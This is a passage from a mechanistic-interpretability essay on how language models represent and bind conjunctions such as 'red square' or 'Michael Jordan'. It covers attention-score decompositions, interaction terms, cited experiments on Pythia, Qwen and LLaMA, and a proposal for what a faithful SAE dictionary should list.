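$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]$$

The table $q k^{\top}$ contains every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. If everything else stays the same, it contributes equally to both averages and cancels in their difference, $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$ indicates how many dimensions the head uses for this comparison.

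In attention heads trained on artificial data with two known variables, the method found the correct number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had room for both. When the head had too little room, it stored the variables in superposition, and the method could not separate them cleanly.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lists of nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a particular object. They analysed nine heads that often attended to the correct box. To isolate the ordering index, they compared the key of the box at the queried object's place in the list with the keys of the other boxes. To isolate the lexical mechanism, they compared the key of the correct box with the key of the same box in a copy of the prompt where a different object replaced the queried one. The box's letter and place in the list stayed the same, so only the object differed.

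The heads usually used two or three dimensions to compare order and nine or ten to compare objects. Neither number seemed to depend on the number of objects in the prompts. If a head had a separate dimension for every place or every object, we would expect both numbers to grow with the list. The heads therefore seem to compare compressed descriptions, and it is unlikely that each place in the list has its own independent tag in these heads.

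The researchers then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either the order information or the object information moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The method left some of the attention scores unexplained, and it requires researchers to decide in advance which kinds of match to look for.

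SAE latents could provide the candidates. Several groups, including Kamath and colleagues (2025), have used them to break down attention scores. Suppose the current token has latents with activations $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, and an earlier token has latents with activations $g_j$ and directions $e_j$. Leaving aside token positions, constant terms and reconstruction error, the score is proportional to

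$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i\, g_j\, (W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K e_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each term describes how well a latent at one token matches a latent at the other.

This could supply the information missing from the example of Alice and France, where the same eight latents were active whichever country Alice lived in. If the question about Alice activates a latent for her tag at the final token, the terms would show whether that tag matches the one at "France" or the one at "Thailand". This would work best with an SAE that gives each tag its own latent, because if the tags are spread over many latents, the match would be spread over many small terms.

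## Which conjunctions must be explicit, and what a dictionary should list

A network might need an explicit representation of "red square" because it would lose information without one, or because a later layer needs the conjunction itself and not just its parts.

A plain sum loses the information about which attribute belongs to which entity only when several pairs share a vector. Even then, the network can preserve the pairing with slots, tags or tensor products instead of a separate direction for every pair.

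Most of the language-model vectors in the experiments above seem to describe only one object, so the sum preserves the information. For these vectors, whether a conjunction must be explicit depends on what later layers do with the parts.

### What later layers can compute from the parts

Suppose that "red" and "square" each have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the fact that a single neuron can then compute "red and square":

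$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$$

The result is 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else. Any later layer can compute this conjunction when needed, so the network doesn't have to store it in advance. The conjunction may never enter the residual stream. If red squares mean "stop", the neuron can add the direction for "stop" directly. A dictionary for the residual stream would then need a latent for "stop", and "red square" would belong only in a dictionary for that layer's neurons.

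Some selections are too hard for one neuron. Olah imagines a later neuron that should be active for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. If the network has a neuron for every colour-shape pair, the later neuron can simply add up the two it wants. If the network has only separate colours and shapes, no choice of weights works, because

$$(\text{black} + \text{circle}) + (\text{white} + \text{triangle}) = (\text{black} + \text{triangle}) + (\text{white} + \text{circle})$$

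The neuron's inputs from the two wanted objects add up to the same total as its inputs from the two unwanted ones. If each wanted object pushes the neuron over its threshold, at least one unwanted object does too. For the same reason, a linear reader cannot compute an exclusive-or, such as "black or a circle, but not both". Two neurons in an intermediate layer solve the problem by each detecting one wanted pair of attributes, which makes them explicit conjunctions.

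A linear reader of separate colours and shapes can compute only functions of the form $a_c + b_s$, with one number for the colour and one for the shape. With 8 colours and 8 shapes, the functions that assign a number to every pair form a 64-dimensional space. The additive functions take up 15 of those dimensions, not 16, because adding 1 to every colour's number and subtracting 1 from every shape's number leaves every sum unchanged. The other 49 dimensions, or $7 \times 7$, are interactions, which the linear reader cannot compute. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, 39 dimensions are additive and 361 are interactions.

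If later layers need only Olah's selection, the network has to store only one extra direction, not 49. A function can also consist mostly of interactions and still be easy to compute with a threshold. For example, the function that is 1 for red squares and 0 for the other 63 pairs has 49/64 of its squared size, about 77%, in the interaction dimensions, but a single neuron can compute it.

The single neuron relies on clean inputs. If a vivid red has strength 2, a vivid red circle gives $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$, the same as an ordinary red square. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can separate two features perfectly even when the next layer cannot compute their conjunction, because the gap between "present" and "absent" may be arbitrarily small. A network with graded or noisy features may therefore benefit more from computing a useful conjunction once and keeping it.

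### Measuring the interaction

The same division into additive and interaction parts applies to a model's activations. Let $h_{c,s}$ be the average activation for colour $c$ and shape $s$, and arrange these averages in a table with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The interaction term is what remains after subtracting the row mean and the column mean and adding back the overall mean:

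$$w_{c,s} = h_{c,s} - \bar{h}_{c,\cdot} - \bar{h}_{\cdot,s} + \bar{h}$$

Here is an example for one entry of the activation vector:

| | Square | Circle | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Blue | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Column mean | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The interaction term for the red square is $9 - 6 - 5.5 + 3.5 = 1$. It is also 1 for the blue circle, and −1 for the other two. If the red square's value were 5 instead of 9, all four terms would be zero, because changing blue to red would add 3 to the value for either shape.

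In a two-by-two table, the shortcut $9 - 3 - 2 + 0 = 4$ gives four times the interaction term. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind calls this quantity the non-linear excess. For features with values 0 and 1, it is 1 for "and", −1 for "or", −2 for an exclusive-or and 0 for any additive function.

A nonzero interaction term is only weak evidence for a conjunction latent, because networks are nonlinear and their activations will rarely be exactly additive. To justify a latent, the term should be clearly larger than the noise, and later layers should use it.

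### Full names

Recalling facts about people is a good candidate for a task that needs explicit conjunctions. A model should recall that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, but these facts are no evidence that someone called Michael Duncan does. As with the black circles and white triangles, a neuron that reads only the sum of a first name and a surname can't be active for both players and inactive for both Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

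Google DeepMind's team studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports. They isolated five feed-forward layers that receive the sum of a first name and a surname and choose between American football, baseball and basketball with 86% accuracy. If a layer's output $f$ were additive, it would satisfy

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

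On a scale from 0% (additive) to 100% (no additive structure), the outputs of most of the layers scored 60% to 70%. The residual stream's score rose from about 30% after the first of these layers to 50% after the last. So the activations for full names have a large interaction term.

Later neurons also seem to use it. For neurons with a direct effect on the predicted sport, the team found that a median of about 23% of the non-linear excess came from the neuron's own activation function. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had computed at least part of the conjunction.

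It is less clear that Pythia has one representation of Michael Jordan for every purpose. When the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him, the neurons that mattered for one fact mostly did not matter for the others. The team considered another explanation, in which early layers give each full name its own vector and later layers use that vector to look up each fact. The vectors would be nearly perpendicular to each other, even for names that share a part, and would form a conjunctive code. If the pure version of this explanation were true, the early layers would contain no information about sports, but probes found some there. The team thinks a looser version may be partly true and says its attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly failed.

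In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found much more compact representations in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they looked for the neuron most strongly and consistently active across different prompts about it. In 99% of cases, this neuron was in the first six layers. For 131 of the 200, multiplying the neuron's activation by a negative number disrupted the model's recall of facts about that entity without destabilising the model. In one example, a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

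They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", setting the vector at "X" to an average over many entities, and activating a single entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when the question included the name, the correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%.

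This is probably the best evidence so far for an explicit entity representation that later layers use. However, Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which favours the method, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models. Multiplying an activation by −3 is also a stronger intervention than removing the neuron, so the contrast with Pythia may be partly due to the difference in methods.

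A neuron can represent an entity without being a conjunction of words. The same neuron usually responded to several spellings and phrasings of Obama's name, which suggests that it represents the person. To show that it also combines "Barack" and "Obama", researchers would have to check that it doesn't respond to people with only one of those names, such as Michelle Obama.

### Idioms and compounds

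To predict what follows an idiom, a model likewise has to compute something specific to the combination of words. "Kick the bucket" means to die, and no fixed contributions from "kick" and "bucket" would produce that meaning without also changing the meaning of "kick the door" and "paint the bucket".

Koromilas and colleagues give this idiom as a reason to add products of latents to an SAE's decoder. Their evidence that the products capture real composition is mixed. The strength of a learned product had almost no correlation with how often its two latents occur together (0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents). This suggests that the products don't merely reflect co-occurrence, but arbitrary products would also have a correlation near zero. In a more direct test, the language model GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of the learned products on whether they matched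 a concept composed of the two parts, and 12% scored above 0.9.

They also steered GPT-2 towards compound concepts. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led it to write about the Keystone XL pipeline. Over 324 combinations of prompts and concepts, steering made the target word more likely, relative to other words, in 71% of cases. But they added only the ordinary directions of the two latents, not the direction for their product. The result shows that GPT-2 can sometimes get from the parts to the compound by itself, which is closer to evidence that the compound doesn't have to be stored.

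A more direct test would compare the vectors at the last word of "kick the bucket", "kick the door", "paint the bucket" and "paint the door". If the model represents the idiom explicitly, the non-linear excess should contain something related to death, and removing it should change how the model continues the text.

### Exclusive-or features

Probes sometimes detect a conjunction that the model has no obvious use for. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half began with "Alice" and the rest with "Bob", and half contained "not". A linear probe on the activations at the final full stop detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. It could not have done this if the two features were encoded additively, so the activations must have had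 an interaction term.

If models explicitly computed the exclusive-or of every combination of features, 20 features would give more than a million results. A commenter under the post suggested that the effect is a byproduct of interference. If "Alice" and "not" compete for the same attention heads or neurons, the model will represent "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can detect even a small difference, as long as it is systematic.

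Other results fit this suggestion. "Not" and "Alice" each corresponded to one of the three directions along which the activations varied most, while the exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth direction. Marks also trained a probe for true statements on "Alice" statements, and it worked on "Bob" statements. If the exclusive-or of "Alice" and truth had been as strong as truth, the probe would have learned a mixture of the two and failed on the "Bob" statements.

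The effect may also vary between models. In another model, a commenter could read similar features with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. A probe for "at least one of the two" would also reach 75%, because it is right for three of the four combinations. This result is therefore no evidence that the model represents the exclusive-or.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the model's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention that changes the model's behaviour. The evidence for the "Alice" and "not" feature still supports only a claim near the bottom, so a dictionary of what the model uses should leave the feature out, even though its interaction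 term is real.

### Many conjunctions in a few neurons

A network with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs, and giving each pair a neuron would be wasteful if only a few features are active together. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a small random subset of the features and is active when at least two of them are present. To read "red and square", we average all the neurons that receive both features. All of these neurons are active when both features are present. Otherwise, only the few that receive some other active pair are active, so the average is small. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

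This layer as a whole represents "red square", and a linear readout can extract it, even though no single neuron represents it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights has the same property, so a probe could find thousands of conjunctions in an untrained layer.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real models. If a probe can read "Alice", "not" and their conjunction from a layer with little error, it can also read the exclusive-or by adding the first two and subtracting twice the conjunction. But when Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, the probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to very wide layers and perfectly clean inputs, but it does suggest that training contributed to the exclusive-or in the original model.

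Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all 4,950 conjunctions of 100 features, with three features active at a time and usually 1,000 neurons. The networks found a different solution, in which every neuron helps to compute every conjunction. Each neuron gives each feature either a small positive weight or a larger negative one, seemingly at random. For any two features, there are therefore four groups of neurons, depending on the signs of the two weights. With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a constant input of 0.05, their outputs are:

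| Features present | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns and subtracting the two middle ones gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which is the conjunction divided by four. Other active features add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. When ten or more features were active, the networks began to depart from this solution, and some learned purely additive ones.

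Newgas trained the networks to output every conjunction, so the experiment can't show that a language model would learn them all. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, show that what a network learns also depends on its loss. They trained networks with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of one input each. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it computed all of them approximately, using five to seven neurons for each function, with overlap between the sets.

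The neuron counts for computing all pairs also leave out the separate weights a later layer needs to read each conjunction it uses. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that have to compute a particular set of conjunctions. Representing $m$ features can take as few as about $\log m$ neurons, but computing $m$ conjunctions takes about $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When $m$ is a million, computing the conjunctions takes around 1,000 neurons, while representing the features can take a few dozen. A network therefore benefits from computing the conjunctions that improve its predictions and skipping most others.

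### What a faithful dictionary would list

A dictionary that lists every readable conjunction would be enormous and mostly irrelevant, but one that lists only parts would leave out Michael Jordan. For a language model, a faithful dictionary should contain:

- Latents for the parts, such as "red", "square", "Jordan" and "France".
- The subspace for tags or ordering indices, kept whole. Tags can vary continuously, so any division into separate latents would be somewhat arbitrary. The dictionary can give a token's coordinates in the subspace instead.
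- Role-marked copies of latents (the echo features from earlier), such as "the previous word is Michael", with a link to the original. If one matrix produces many of the copies, the dictionary should include the matrix.
- A conjunction latent wherever there is an interaction term that later layers use. Its direction should be the interaction term alone, since the latents for the parts already account for the rest of the vector.
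- The rule by which later layers match tokens, such as the matrix $H$ that compares the tags of names with those of countries.

Ordinary SAE training can produce latents, but it doesn't supply the links or the matching rule. Propositional probes include a matching rule, though only for a fixed list of relations. A dictionary for vectors that hold many pairs may need to include more. For the image summaries where linear probes recovered little of the pairing and quadratic probes recovered much more, it would also have to specify which latents to multiply.

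Take the sentence "Michael Jordan is in France and Tim Duncan is in Thailand." The main entries would be:

| Token | Part | Role-marked copy | Conjunction | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Jordan | previous word is Michael | Michael Jordan | name tag 0 |
| France | France | partner is Michael Jordan | none | country tag 0 |
| Duncan | Duncan | previous word is Tim | Tim Duncan | name tag 1 |
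| Thailand | Thailand | partner is Tim Duncan | none | country tag 1 |

The matching rule pairs each name tag with the country tag of the same number. If the two countries swap places in the sentence, nothing changes at "Jordan" and "Duncan", but at "France" the copy becomes "partner is Tim Duncan" and the tag becomes country tag 1.

"Michael Jordan" gets a latent because the model has to look up facts that neither name provides alone, while "Michael Jordan is in France" doesn't get one because the two tokens and the matching rule already contain that fact. The table combines mechanisms found in different models, so any one model may have only some of these entries.

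The dictionary can be much smaller if it doesn't list every combination of person and country. With 1,000 first names, 1,000 surnames, 5,000 known people and 200 countries, it needs 7,200 latents for names, people and countries. Copies of the first names and people add 6,000, for a total of 13,200 latents and two tag subspaces. A latent for every combination of person and country would require a million.

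### Does the dictionary describe the data or the model?

One objection is that a dictionary may reflect patterns in the data that the model does not use. For example, the first layers of a network that draws animals might turn a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the remaining layers might draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the fifty numbers could easily find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because the requests cluster around such animals. But the drawing layers don't need the concept of a giraffe. If someone sets the numbers to suitable values, these layers will draw a unicorn, even if there were no unicorns in the training data.

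This is a serious problem when researchers choose dictionaries by sparsity and reconstruction alone. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from random initialization scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. The specification above would exclude "giraffe" because the activation is just a sum of fifty contributions and the drawing layers use nothing specific to giraffes.

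But to find that out, a researcher has to think of size and furriness first, which could be difficult with only a list of animals. A language model may be a somewhat easier case, since it performs a huge number of different tasks but only a few at a time. If an SAE doesn't have room for a thousand animals in every task, training should favor learning the fifty variables instead.

### Is there one correct list?

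Another objection is that there may be no correct list of latents. Leask and colleagues argued this after comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show that even the question of whether two dictionaries share a latent can have several answers. Two latents may have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or always be active together but have perpendicular directions. Both can happen even if the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

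The choice of parts is also a problem for conjunctions. In Marks's data, each statement either contains "not" or doesn't, is true or false, and names the right or the wrong country for a city. Any two of these properties determine the third through an exclusive-or. For example, "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar" contains "not", is true and names the wrong country. Naming the right country is an interaction if the parts are negation and truth, but truth is the interaction if the parts are negation and naming the right country. We can't tell from the formula for the interaction term which description is better.

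The order of the model's computation may show which feature is derived. Given "Chicago is not in Madagascar", the model presumably works out whether Chicago is in Madagascar before it takes the "not" into account. If so, changing the geographical information in an early layer should change the model's representation of truth in a later one, but changing that later representation should leave the geographical information as it was. That would be a good reason to treat truth as the derived feature.

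This still wouldn't produce a unique dictionary, and I don't think it has to. Two dictionaries can divide a subspace differently and still make the same predictions about the effects of changing an activation. The specification requires these predictions to be right, which is weaker than requiring the one true set of latents.

### Composites as summaries

Composite latents can be useful even when they aren't faithful. Someone who monitors a model for threats against a particular person may prefer one latent for such threats to separate latents for "threat", the name and the matching tags. A dictionary can include this latent as long as it marks it as a summary and lists the parts it stands for, so that nobody mistakes it for something the model stores separately.

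However, summaries could fail on unfamiliar combinations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data in which some concepts never occurred together. When tested on those combinations, the SAEs recovered the concepts poorly. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse description of each input did not solve the problem, but using the same method with the correct dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The main problem was therefore the directions in the learned dictionaries. A direction can be wrong because it merges concepts, and a monitor built on such directions might miss a threat against one target that it would recognise against another.

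### How to decide a particular case

Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active for Michael Jordan. The following experiment could show whether it deserves a place in the dictionary:

1. Collect the activations at the surname for Michael Jordan, Michael Smith, Keith Jordan and Keith Smith, averaged over many prompts.
2. Predict the vector for Michael Jordan as if the parts were additive, by adding the vectors for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan and subtracting the one for Keith Smith.
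3. Subtract the prediction from the real vector. Check whether the difference is similar in a second set of prompts.
4. Replace the real vector with the prediction and ask which sport Michael Jordan plays. As a control, change the real vector by the same amount in a random direction.
5. Add the difference to the vector for Keith Smith and ask which sport he plays.

The possible results have different consequences for the dictionary:

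| Result | What to list |
|---|---|
| The difference is no larger than the noise | Only the parts |
| The difference is reliable, but removing it changes nothing | Only the parts, with a note about the unused interaction |
| Removing the difference removes the answer, and adding it makes Keith Smith a basketball player | The parts and a conjunction latent |

The removal and the transfer could also give conflicting results. For example, the model might need both the difference and the word "Jordan" to find the sport. In that case the model uses an interaction, but the latent doesn't represent the person independently of his name.

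The experiment needs a separate run for each layer. In an early layer, the model may answer correctly from the prediction because later layers can still compute the conjunction from the parts. The conjunction has to be explicit only from the layer where the replacement starts to change the model's answers. If the SAE has a "Michael Jordan" latent before that layer, the SAE has probably merged features that the model still represents separately.

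The hardest part is ruling out simple damage. The prediction combines three real vectors and may not resemble any that normally occur in the model, so a wrong answer might have nothing to do with a missing conjunction. The random control helps with this, and so would checking that the model can still answer a question that depends only on the surname, such as what its first letter is. Yona and colleagues' use of another entity's neuron suggests a further control for the transfer, which is to add the difference for a baseball player and see whether the answer changes to baseball.

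When a vector describes two objects, the experiment on a latent such as "red square" should also include the earlier test of whether the latent responds differently when the objects exchange colours. If it does, swapping the part of the vector that differs between the two scenes would show whether the model uses the pairing when asked for the square's colour.
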